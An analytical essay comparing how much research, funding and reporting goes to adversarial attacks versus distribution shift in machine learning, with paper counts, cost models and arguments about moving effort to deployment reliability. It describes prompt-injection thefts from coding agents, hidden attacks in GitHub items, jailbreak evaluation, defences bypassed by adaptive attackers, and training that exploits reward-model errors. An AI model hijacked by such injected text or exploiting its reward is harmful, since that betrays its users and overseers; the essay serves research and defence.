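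The press also selects which events become public. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfakes of famous people, are probably overreported, while harms that build up gradually are rarely reported. A sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases at a hospital produces no single event for a journalist to report. Suppose that distribution shift causes 1,000 harmful failures in a year and deepfake fraud causes 100. If 1% of the failures and 30% of the frauds reach the news, a catalogue will contain 10 failures and 30 frauds, and fraud will appear three times as common as failures from distribution shift when it is a tenth as common.

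Attacks are harder to count because victims may not report them, for fear of lawsuits, lost customers or further attacks. Anonymous surveys remove some of these reasons for silence, which may partly explain why attacks are more prominent in surveys than in catalogues. But companies have similar reasons to hide a model that performs badly, and they may not notice the attack or the poor performance at all. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitoring, reported 38% of incidents. If the companies that run these services depend so heavily on people to notice failures, smaller organisations probably miss many.

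Even with better definitions and more honest reporting, incident catalogues would still leave out exposure, which here means the number of agent runs with and without an attacker. Suppose a catalogue recorded every harmful event, and these were 50 attacks on coding agents and 50 failures without an attacker. If attackers had targeted 1,000 runs and another 10 million runs had involved no attacker, an attacked run would be 10,000 times as likely to end in harm, though total harm from the two causes might still be equal. Someone adding up harm across society needs the totals, but a company deciding how to protect an agent that strangers can reach needs the rate of harm per run. The Agent Incident Registry can't supply that rate because public reports do not include the number of runs.

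## How research papers and funding are divided

Researchers have written more papers about adversarial attacks than about distribution shift, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as research on shift. At one leading conference, the ratio is about three to one if shift research includes only papers explicitly labelled as such, and nearly even if it also includes some neighbouring fields. Funding is harder to divide because several grant programmes pay for work on both problems and companies rarely publish what they spend on testing and monitoring. There appears to be no published total for either problem.

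### A list of 16,503 papers

The best-known count is a list of adversarial-example papers that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept for years. The list had passed 1,000 papers by November 2019, when he last updated a related reading list for beginners (Carlini, 2018). It had reached 13,697 when his updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list and had added another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, for a total of 16,503.

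The list grew by about 180 papers a month between late 2019 and September 2025, and has grown by about 240 a month since. Some of this increase may come from a change of method. Waseda University, which continues Carlini's list, scores each new paper with a program trained on the wording of the papers on his list, and includes every paper that scores at least 40%. Of the 226 papers for August 2026, only 40 score 90% or more. Papers scoring below 90% include some on poisoning and jailbreaks, and one on using machine learning to protect websites from malicious database commands, where the model is the defence rather than the target.

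The program has an AUC of 0.998 on papers it wasn't trained on, so it almost always ranks a paper from Carlini's list above one that isn't on the list. This is less impressive if most of the papers not on the list had nothing to do with attacks, and the AUC doesn't show how many of the borderline papers belong on the list.

A bigger problem is that nobody seems to keep a similar list for distribution shift. The existing list shows that attack research is a large field, but not whether it is larger than research on distribution shift. The two subjects also overlap. The August papers include a method for detecting both unfamiliar inputs and attacks, and a study of attacks on software that monitors malware data for drift.

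In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) put the number of papers on adversarial machine learning at more than 2,300 in six years, but cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models.

### A research map without distribution shift

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) seems to offer a more direct comparison. Toner and Acharya used CSET's map of science, which groups papers by how they cite each other, and found three clusters with substantial research on robustness. The largest had 4,406 of the 6,154 papers (72%), and almost all of them were about adversarial examples. The second had 967 papers on adversarial examples, poisoning and similar attacks. The third had 781, mostly about testing and verifying models.

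The search method made a result like this likely. Toner and Acharya started with clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of their keywords. Their robustness keywords included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", along with engineering terms such as "safety margin" and "graceful degradation". They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term in so many areas of machine learning. A cluster of 2,000 papers on adapting models to new hospitals would have entered the search only if at least 100 of them used one of the chosen keywords.

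Leaving out the term made sense for a project looking for compact groups of safety papers, and Toner and Acharya describe their work as exploratory. But the 72% is the share of attack research among the robustness papers their search could find, so it doesn't measure how much research there was on distribution shift.

The amounts of research on adversarial attacks and distribution shift are hard to compare, probably partly because the papers are grouped differently. People who study attacks tend to cite one another, so their papers form a recognisable cluster, while research on shift is scattered across subjects such as medical imaging, speech recognition and robotics. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found that the term "security" was concentrated in relatively few research clusters. CSET also reports that "reliability" and "robustness" are the trustworthy AI terms that appear most often in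 publications, but warns that a paper can use such a word without discussing the subject. Attack research is easier to count because it has its own vocabulary and cluster, so it may look larger than it is.

### Both subjects at one conference

The best available comparison comes from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR makes both rejected and accepted papers public, so a count of submissions isn't affected by reviewers' tastes. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) collected 24,445 submissions from 2017 to 2024 and used author-supplied keywords to sort 53.4% of them into 45 classes, five of which are relevant here.

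| Class | Submissions | Main keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 870 | Adversarial robustness, adversarial training, adversarial examples |
| Out-of-distribution | 275 | Distribution shift, out-of-distribution detection, out-of-distribution generalisation |
| Transfer learning | 419 | Transfer learning, domain adaptation, domain generalisation |
| Continual learning | 313 | Continual learning, lifelong learning |
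| Robustness | 175 | Robustness |

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising unfamiliar inputs. In domain generalisation, a model learns from several settings, such as photographs and sketches, so that it works in a new one. Domain adaptation adjusts the model using some data from the new setting. Continual learning means training a model on new tasks or data without making it forget the old ones.

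If only the out-of-distribution class counts as research on shift, attack papers outnumber shift papers by 3.2 to 1. Including transfer learning lowers the ratio to 1.25 to 1. If continual learning counts as well, there are 1,007 papers on shift and 870 on attacks.

The narrowest count leaves out domain adaptation and domain generalisation, which are plainly about distribution shift. The broadest includes transfer learning, although many people who work on it just want to reuse a model for a new task with less data. A count of keywords gives a reasonable middle figure. The four keywords in the out-of-distribution class appear 300 times, and domain adaptation and domain generalisation together add another 300. The keywords in the adversarial class appear 1,138 times, or 1.9 times as often. Two of these, "adversarial learning" and plain "adversarial", can also refer to methods that train two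 networks against each other for other purposes. Without them, the ratio is 1.6 to 1. One paper can have several keywords, so these are ratios of keywords rather than papers.

This method probably misses more research on shift than on attacks, because shift goes by many names, while nearly all the keywords for attacks contain the word "adversarial". González-Márquez and Kobak used only the 200 most frequent keywords, and neither "covariate shift" nor "concept drift" is in their table. A fairer count would still find more papers on attacks, but the ratio at ICLR is probably closer to two to one than to what Carlini's list suggests.

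ICLR is also only one conference. Yu and colleagues gathered 83 tests of radiology models at new hospitals. These tests are research on distribution shift, though they aren't labeled that way, and such studies mostly appear in medical journals. Security conferences publish attack papers too, but counting papers from every discipline would probably narrow the gap further.

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) found an imbalance by a different method in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. They searched an engineering database for papers about robustness in deep learning, mainly for computer vision, published between January 2012 and July 2021. They wanted studies of natural corruption and found 53. Nearly half of the papers they excluded dealt only with attacks, even though none of their search terms referred to attacks.

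However, the search required a word beginning with "robust". Researchers who study attacks use such words constantly, while those who study shift often write about "generalisation" or "adaptation" instead. Drenkow and colleagues also treat natural corruption as rare conditions within the usual distribution, distinct from a change in the distribution itself. Their 53 studies therefore cover only part of the research on natural failures, and the review is better evidence about corrupted images than about new hospitals or changing disease rates.

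### AI safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 classification covers far more papers but is less useful for this comparison. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. It labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. Of these, 298 were about adversarial robustness and 286 about red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Together they are a quarter of the safety papers and about 1% of all the papers.

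None of the 17 categories of safety research is specifically for distribution shift. Reliability is in a separate class with truthfulness and explainability, so a paper on whether a model still works at a new hospital would probably be there or among the papers on general capabilities. Papers on shift are missing from the safety categories because of how the project defined safety, so their absence does not indicate how much research exists.

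The figure for adversarial robustness also seems too low to include all the attack papers. González-Márquez and Kobak found that ICLR accepted 31% of submissions on average, with no systematic differences between topics. At that rate, ICLR alone would have accepted about 270 of its 870 adversarial submissions from 2017 to 2024. That is nearly as many as the 298 papers in the classification's count for three conferences, although the years differ. The safety class was meant for risks from advanced AI, so the language model probably put many papers about fooling image classifiers in other classes.

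### Changes since 2022

Attack research seems to have lost some prominence at ICLR between 2022 and 2023. *Visualize ICLR 2023 OpenReview Data* ranks submission keywords by frequency. Adversarial training fell from 19th to 47th place, adversarial robustness from 18th to 30th and adversarial attack from 25th to 38th. Domain generalisation rose from 55th to 36th and distribution shift from 46th to 43rd, but domain adaptation fell from 28th to 39th. Submissions increased by 46% that year, from 3,407 to 4,966, so a topic could drop in the ranking and still gain papers.

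ICLR 2026 had 19,809 submissions, and according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, the eight most frequent keywords were all versions of "large language model", "reinforcement learning" or "benchmark". Research on adversarial attacks or distribution shift could have grown a lot and still be missing from the top eight. The least frequent of the eight appeared 329 times, whereas "adversarial robustness" appeared only 241 times in all ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024.

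Waseda's list suggests that the number of attack papers has kept rising while machine learning as a whole has also grown. The subjects of attack papers have changed too. Many of the August 2026 papers concern jailbreaks, prompt injection or robots controlled by language models. Older counts consist largely of papers about images, so they poorly reflect what attack researchers study now.

### Grants and government programmes

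In early 2019, the US military research agency DARPA announced one programme on adversarial attacks and another on distribution shift. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was for systems that can recognise and adapt to situations they weren't prepared for, which DARPA illustrated with a game of chess whose rules change partway through. DARPA pays for such research through many separate contracts, so having one programme for each problem doesn't mean it divided its money equally.

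Other funding programmes are harder to classify under either adversarial attacks or distribution shift. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with some of the money coming from the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme sought ways to ensure that systems that learn from data behave safely, including under unexpected conditions, so it could support research on either topic. Counting the whole $20 million under one topic instead of the other would change the difference between their totals by $40 million.

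Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded research on attacks more visibly than research on distribution shift. In 2021 it made a series of grants to university researchers for work on adversarial robustness, and early in 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research. Adversarial machine learning was one of the five groups of topics in that call, and no group was specifically about ordinary distribution shift. The $40 million also covered other subjects, such as interpretability.

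The UK AI Security Institute's grants also cover both problems. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" AI safety, which includes deepfakes, cyberattacks, and AI systems that fail unexpectedly in sectors such as finance. The institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, is mainly about keeping advanced AI under control and doesn't clearly belong to either category.

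Even a complete list of programmes wouldn't show how funding is divided between adversarial attacks and distribution shift unless it gave the amount each project received. The projects listed in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, include one on why an attack designed for one model also works on others, one on stress-testing language models and one on a framework for assuring their safety. The first is clearly about attacks, but the other two could deal with attacks, unfamiliar inputs or both.

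Acknowledgements in papers give little information about funding. Among the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 classification, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, and no other charitable funder appears in more than about ten. Only about 600 have a confirmed connection to any of the safety organisations or funders the project tracked. Most of the others were presumably funded by universities, companies and general government grants, which don't have to describe their purpose as either security or reliability.

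### What companies spend

Companies that use AI probably spend more on keeping their models reliable than these programmes do, but most of that spending isn't reported separately. When a hospital employee adjusts the threshold of a sepsis model, or a robotaxi company collects examples of chains and gates, the cost is part of a salary or a general engineering budget. If 1,000 companies each paid one person $150,000 a year to check how well their models work, they would spend $150 million a year, more than the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the two British programmes offered in total over several years.

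Spending on defences against attacks is also partly hidden. Facebook's spam defences and an antivirus company's work on its detectors are product costs, which few companies report separately. Some of this work addresses both distribution shift and attacks. The analysts who labelled difficult pages for the phishing detector corrected its mistakes on new logos as well as blurred ones, so dividing their wages between the two problems would require deciding how to count each page.

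It is risky to infer from research grants that society neglects reliability, because companies may spend heavily on local fixes for distribution shift without publishing research on it. They may also spend very little on either research or fixes. The spending figures are too incomplete to answer the separate question of whether more effort should go to reliability.

### Why attack research grew faster

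Adversarial examples gave researchers a precise problem early on. A researcher can take a standard set of images, decide how far an attacker may change each pixel, run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. Others can then try to beat that number under the same rules. This makes results comparable, but not necessarily realistic. Drenkow and colleagues observe that clear, formal definitions of robustness were lacking outside research on attacks, and they found hardly any in the 53 studies of natural corruption they reviewed.

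A precise target also gives researchers reasons to keep publishing, because both proposing a defence and breaking one can produce a paper. By 2018, 18 defences had turned out to be weaker than first reported, which disappointed anyone who needed protection but gave researchers more work to do.

Progress on distribution shift was harder to demonstrate than the success of an attack. Taori and colleagues mention a comparison of eight domain generalisation algorithms in which ordinary training did as well or better, so a researcher who proposes another algorithm may have little improvement to report. A new attack on an undefended image classifier, however, usually causes a large drop in accuracy, such as CLIP's fall from 75.5% to zero.

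Attack experiments are also cheap to start, since they often need only a public dataset, a public model and some computing time, whereas Recht and colleagues had to collect and check new photographs, and the Michigan team needed thousands of patients' records. Cost is a plausible explanation but hard to confirm, because researchers rarely publish what they spend. It fits attacks better than defences, because adversarial training needs much more computing. That may be one reason most of the papers Apruzzese and colleagues found at security conferences focused on attacks.

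Cost and convenience seem to have shaped research on natural failures too. Of the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, 25 focused on camera or sensor problems, such as noise, which a program can easily add to an existing image. Only nine focused on environmental conditions, such as rain and poor lighting. Many researchers also used the same published benchmarks of corrupted images, which suggests that researchers favor convenient tests whether or not they are studying attacks.

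Early fame probably helped as well. The papers that introduced adversarial examples showed that a change too small for people to see could make a classifier label a school bus or a white dog as an ostrich. Toner and Acharya note that a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), had received more than 6,000 citations. Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and faster from around 2017. They suggest that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

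The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because other areas of machine learning grew too. CSET found that research clusters on explainable AI and on federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places, also grew rapidly after 2017. Much of the growth in attack research may have come from the general boom in machine learning.

Many researchers may also have cared more about what adversarial examples show about classifiers than about security. González-Márquez and Kobak treated "understanding", "rethinking" or a question mark in a paper's title as a rough sign of controversy, and found such titles concentrated in certain topics, including adversarial examples. A classifier that fails on an image people can't tell from the original raises an interesting question about what it has learned, even if no criminal would use such an image. This interest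 could help explain why so much of the work used photographs.

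## Arguments for and against moving effort to deployment reliability

Some people want to move effort from research on adversarial attacks to deployment reliability, meaning how dependably a system works in actual use, including the monitoring, fallback procedures and human checks around the model. They argue that much research on attacks assumes attackers who don't exist, that resisting those attacks does little for performance on ordinary inputs, and that most companies would lose money by buying the protection. There is good evidence for each claim, but it is more useful for deciding which attacks to study, and who should pay for protection, than for deciding whether to study attacks at all.

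### Attackers in papers and attackers in practice

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues criticised papers on defences against slight changes to an input. They examined the crimes that these papers gave as motivation and asked what a sensible criminal would do instead. If a driver subtly alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera's software, a person can still read the plate in the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate is meant to defeat both. Someone who makes a cash machine misread a cheque leaves the bank with an image that contradicts the payment, so a traditional forgery may work better. An intruder at a guarded checkpoint needs a disguise that also fools the guard.

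An attacker might not need to alter any inputs and could simply submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". Many defences make it easier by raising the error rate on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also tried two crude attacks on the best defence then available for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence with changes within the size limit it was designed for. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled the defended model after a median of six attempts, and changing only the background worked every time.

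Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that an error can matter even if it is extremely rare among possible inputs, because attackers look for errors that are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other models. A test set of ordinary inputs is realistic only if no attacker is ever present, but a test made up entirely of attacks is just as unrealistic, so Goodfellow wanted researchers to estimate the actual mixture of ordinary inputs and attacks.

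None of this implies that research on attacks should stop. Gilmer and colleagues praise work on a spam filter that resisted deliberate misspellings, because spammers were using them at the time. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urged researchers to attack and defend real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, where some of the usual assumptions fail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) wrote that adversarial machine learning had not seriously threatened complex systems outside the laboratory. They proposed using its methods to protect people, for example by invisibly altering a personal photograph so that an image generator can't convincingly edit it. The thefts from Bankr and Cline have since made their claim about the threat out of date. Because the thieves used messages and bug reports rather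 than tiny changes to pixels, the thefts also strengthen the case for studying realistic attacks.

The second claim, about transfer, is that adversarial examples can be seen as the worst cases of distribution shift, which makes them less special. Models pick up any pattern that helps on the training data, including fine detail that looks plain grey to people, and they fail when an attacker or a new camera changes that pattern. On this view, research limited to tiny alterations has little to do with security or reliability, and researchers should test models against many more kinds of change.

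Taori and colleagues found a weak correlation between resistance to attacks and performance on new photographs, which supports this criticism. But a model that copes well with several natural shifts can still be vulnerable to attacks, as CLIP was. A funder who moved all the money to distribution shift therefore couldn't expect that work to protect against attacks too.

### When a robust model pays for itself

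The third claim is easiest to examine with a calculation. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by $z$. Attackers supply a share $p$ of the inputs. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and an error on an attacked input costs $c_a$. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs no more often than on others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

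$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives $c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n(1-p)\,z$. The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its additional ordinary errors cost. With $r=c_a/c_n$, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

$$z=\frac{rpA}{1-p+rp}$$

The paper's simplified equation omits a $z$, but the numerical example after it is correct. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors are equally serious, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

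| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Largest loss of accuracy worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 | 48 points |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.1 points |

The 48-point figure is so large because the attacks in that row cost about 20 times as much as all the ordinary errors together, though few people would use a model that is right 47% of the time. Raff and colleagues agree that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank can often recover a bad loan from an honest borrower, but not from a fraudster who has moved the money abroad.

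Training costs count against the robust model. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, while Wang and colleagues put the additional cost for vision-language models at five to ten times. Suppose ordinary training costs $10,000, robust training costs 100 times as much, and the robust model loses half a point of accuracy. If 1% of inputs are attacked and every error costs $1, the robust model saves 0.45 cents per prediction and needs 220 million predictions to recover the extra $990,000 spent on training.

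A robust model may also not stop every attack. TeCoA, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images, raised accuracy under attack from zero to 42.5% and lost only 0.6 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. If errors on attacked and ordinary images were equally harmful, TeCoA would be worth using once attackers supplied more than about 1.4% of the inputs. But a company's pictures might be more like the naturally shifted test sets, on which TeCoA lost 21 points. If it protected against attacks equally well there, attackers would have to supply about a third of all inputs before it was worth using.

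Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison with a similar result. One defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the kind of attack it was designed for. Another was never the best choice, because either the first defence or the undefended model always did better.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models. They make exceptions for governments, whose adversaries include other states, for banks, and for successful suppliers whose models run inside other companies' products. The advice is reasonable for companies, but it doesn't imply that funders should support less robustness research. Robust models are a poor choice for most companies partly because they are expensive and less accurate, and successful research could reduce both problems.

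Raff and colleagues' calculation leaves out distribution shift, but it is easy to add. Suppose shift lowers accuracy by $s$ on inputs that nobody has attacked. The average cost per prediction is then $c_n(1-p)s$ for shift and $c_a p$ for attacks, if every attack succeeds. Attacks cost more when

$$p>\frac{s}{r+s}$$

The table shows this threshold for different values of $s$ and $r$.

| Accuracy lost to shift | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
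|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 points | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 points | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |

A spam filter could easily be above these thresholds, because spammers send so much mail. For agents on GitHub, where about one item in 3.3 million contained a hidden attack, a 5-point loss from distribution shift would do more harm than the attacks unless each attack did about 165,000 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. An attack could be that damaging if it stole the credential for publishing widely used software and a typical mistake wasted a dollar of a programmer's time. But most of the hidden attacks would fail, so a successful one would have to do even more damage.

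These thresholds compare harm, not how much of it money could prevent.

### Attackers who adapt

The main weakness of the break-even calculation is that it treats the share of attacks as fixed, although criminals do more of whatever works. If a successful method spread and raised the share of attacks from 0.001% to 1%, the acceptable loss of accuracy in the example would rise from 0.1 to 48 points, and a company that had relied on past records would have bought the wrong model. AI tools make such a change more likely by making attacks cheaper.

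Raff and colleagues accept this argument for the long run and think companies should at least include robustness in their long-term plans. But in the interview study they cite, only six of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

Attackers' ability to adapt also weakens the case for many existing defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that attackers repeatedly got past defences built into image classifiers, then did the same with language models with little extra effort. A defence that stops earlier attacks may offer little protection once attackers know about it. Yet *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of work on agents that search the web and write reports, found almost no tests in which the attacker knew the defence and tried to defeat it. Of the 14 studies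 that evaluated defences, eight relied on prompts or on detecting suspicious text, both of which existing attacks had already bypassed.

A company that checks a random sample of its model's decisions and retrains quickly may be able to respond to new attacks even if the model isn't robust. This works for spam, where each successful attack does little damage, but it works badly when the first successful attack can empty an account or publish malware under the company's name.

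### Rare attacks with severe consequences

A few very damaging attacks could also cost more than all the ordinary failures on record. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $1 billion, and distribution shift causes 5,000 errors a year that cost $1,000 each. The expected yearly loss is $10 million from attacks and $5 million from shift. But there is a 95% chance that five years of records would contain no such attack, and a reader could wrongly conclude that shift was the only problem.

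Nobody can check the 1% figure. If the true chance is 0.01%, the expected loss from attacks falls to $100,000, or 2% of the loss from shift. Anyone arguing from rare catastrophes therefore has to identify a plausible attacker and a route to the damage, and give some reason to think that the proposed research would close that route. The argument is fairly convincing for an agent that can publish software to millions of computers, since the Cline case has already shown the route on a smaller scale, but much less so for stickers on road signs.

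Severe failures can happen without an attacker, and reliability engineers have long planned for them. Safety-critical industries set explicit targets for the probability of a catastrophic failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which concerns the severity of the consequences. Moving effort to reliability in this sense would include work on the worst outcomes, whatever caused them.

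Attack benchmarks may not measure catastrophic outcomes well. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists untested assumptions in robustness research, including that a fixed set of attacks represents safety and that average robustness approximates worst-case safety. If the second assumption is false, a rising benchmark score overstates how safe a system is in use. More funding for benchmark papers may therefore not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

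### What worst-case tests reveal

Some people value research on attacks mainly because it shows what a model has failed to learn. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes resistance to attack as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance, since an image classifier can beat people on normal pictures and still do far worse than any person on altered ones.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied a network that classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none under attack. For each category, such as "cat", they generated images that the network assigned to that category with more than 90% confidence, and measured in how many independent ways those images varied. Real pictures in a category varied in roughly 10 to 20 ways, depending on the measure. By one of these measures, the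 generated images varied in about 3,060 ways, out of a maximum of 3,072. Many of them look like random noise to people. No test on ordinary photographs would reveal that a network that recognises cats also classifies an enormous number of other images as cats.

Among 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range of images resisted attacks better. Even the most robust accepted a far wider range than a person would. The correlation doesn't prove that narrowing the range would make a network robust, although a simplified geometric model gives a reason to expect it.

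The discovery matters to someone who runs a system only if such inputs can reach that system. A hospital scanner doesn't produce images of random noise, so the hospital would learn more from testing the model on its own patients' scans. Raff and colleagues similarly see understanding what models learn as a lasting reason to study attacks, but they don't expect research done for that reason to improve deployed systems. Their reason supports funding the research from a basic science budget rather than a company's security budget.

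### Optimisation without an attacker

Curiosity and practical need are harder to tell apart when a developer uses one model to train another. A reward model learns from people's judgements to score answers, and training then adjusts a language model to get higher scores. If the reward model overrates some strange kind of answer, training will tend to push the language model towards it. The effect is very similar to an attack, even though nobody has tried to fool the reward model.

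Zack M. Davis (2024) argues in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a function that judges nearly all natural inputs correctly isn't safe if a developer uses it to direct an enormous search through unnatural ones. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in a million. If training samples 1,000 independent answers, the chance that at least one is overrated is 0.1%. If it samples 10 million, the chance exceeds 99.99%, and training is likely to select an overrated answer. Gilmer and colleagues mention an experiment on artificial data in which a model erred less than once in 100 million random cases, yet an attacker could reliably find its errors.

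This is distribution shift under the rule that sorts failures by intent, since nobody chose the inputs to cause an error. But collecting typical examples won't fix it, because the search moves towards whatever errors remain. Methods for resisting attacks are therefore relevant even when there is no attacker.

People have long disagreed about whether those methods can succeed. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, predicted that trained networks would keep odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find. He would have recommended giving Goodfellow $1 billion to work on the problem if Goodfellow could use the money. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that larger networks and more data would probably make adversarial training effective, at least against small changes to images.

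Davis leans tentatively towards Christiano's view, citing experiments in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers to resist attacks and then attacked them again with larger changes to the pictures. These changes also altered what people saw when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. The classifiers' remaining errors had therefore become more like human ones. Newer results from Salvatore and colleagues are less encouraging, because their most robust networks still accepted far too many images.

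A commenter on Davis's essay raised a more practical objection. Adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker can change, so that the altered input keeps its correct label. Training against a reward model has no such limit, so people would have to label the strange answers, which is slow, and they sometimes make mistakes.

The reward-model argument is probably the best reason to keep funding worst-case research where no attacker is expected. It applies mainly to developers who train models against a reward model. A clinic that uses a finished classifier to read scans isn't searching for inputs that raise the classifier's score, so the argument isn't a reason for the clinic to buy a robust one.

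### Whether anyone can measure progress

Work on an important problem is still a poor use of money if nobody can tell whether it is succeeding. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that success has become harder to judge as research has moved from image classifiers to language models. Carlini, a co-author, exposed many of the weak defences from the earlier period of research on image classifiers.

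Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the size limit that researchers can place on changes to an image, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. If a model repeats a harmful sentence because a user asked it to, it isn't clear that anyone has found a weakness. Automated searches work poorly on text, so human experts still find the best attacks, and defenders can't easily test a model thoroughly.

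Scoring is another problem. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

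Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack. They doubt that the worst case has improved much, because most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. They also discuss the view that layers of safeguards may reduce failures enough, even if the model itself is not robust. Such safeguards have protected users, but complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

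Rando and colleagues give two good reasons for research on attacks: exposing weaknesses that could cause clear and immediate harm, and understanding models scientifically. For the scientific work, they favour narrow, well-defined problems. In an earlier paper, Gilmer and colleagues criticised one such problem for having no realistic attacker, but they objected mainly to researchers presenting artificial problems as security work. A funder can support both kinds of research if researchers state which kind each project is and the funder judges security projects by whether they protect a real system.

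Current work on agents still falls short of that standard. *Security of Deep Research Agents* bases its percentages on 34 studies, of which 19 used simulated or stored data and 11 used the live web. Only five focused on proposing defences, and none tested a complete attack on a commercial research product by planting false information.

Progress on reliability can be easier to measure, because a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, and a company can count how often staff correct its model. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that making an agent more capable doesn't necessarily make it more reliable, so developers have to test reliability separately. An agent that completes a task once may fail when a user repeats the same request, and an average score doesn't show this.

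### What each kind of work would pay for

Moving effort to reliability would mean spending more on checks, local testing, fallback procedures and staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a few users before everyone else. Money for security would instead go to adversarial training and to limits on what a compromised system can do. Several of these measures help with both attacks and distribution shift, while others help with one and make the other worse.

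| Measure | Distribution shift | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checks of random decisions | Reveal falling accuracy | Reveal evasion, if the experts can recognise it |
| Passing uncertain cases to a person | Catches many unfamiliar inputs | Misses attacks that make the model confident |
| Staged release | Limits how many people a new error affects | Helps less if attackers wait for the full release |
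| Adversarial training | Often lowers accuracy | Improves resistance to attacks like those in training |
| Adapting a model during use | Can restore accuracy | Gives attackers a way to influence the model |
| Limits on an agent's permissions | Reduce damage from mistaken actions | Reduce damage from hijacked agents |

Adapting a model during use can improve its reliability but reduce its security. The model adjusts to the inputs it receives, which helps when a camera or an environment changes. But *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this adjustment to make the model misclassify one chosen input. The other predictions look normal, so a monitor for a general drop in accuracy could miss the attack.

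Monitoring helps with both distribution shift and attacks. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that strange behaviour may come from genuine but unfamiliar input or from an attack, so the same alarm can prompt an investigation of both. An alarm that is too sensitive wastes people's time, though. *USAD* (2026) tests a detector on groups of attacked images and on the harmless re-collected photographs for CIFAR-10. One version caught every attacked group but also flagged 7.8% of the harmless ones. With a looser threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless groups, it still caught almost all the attacks. A single altered image among thousands of normal ones would be harder to detect.

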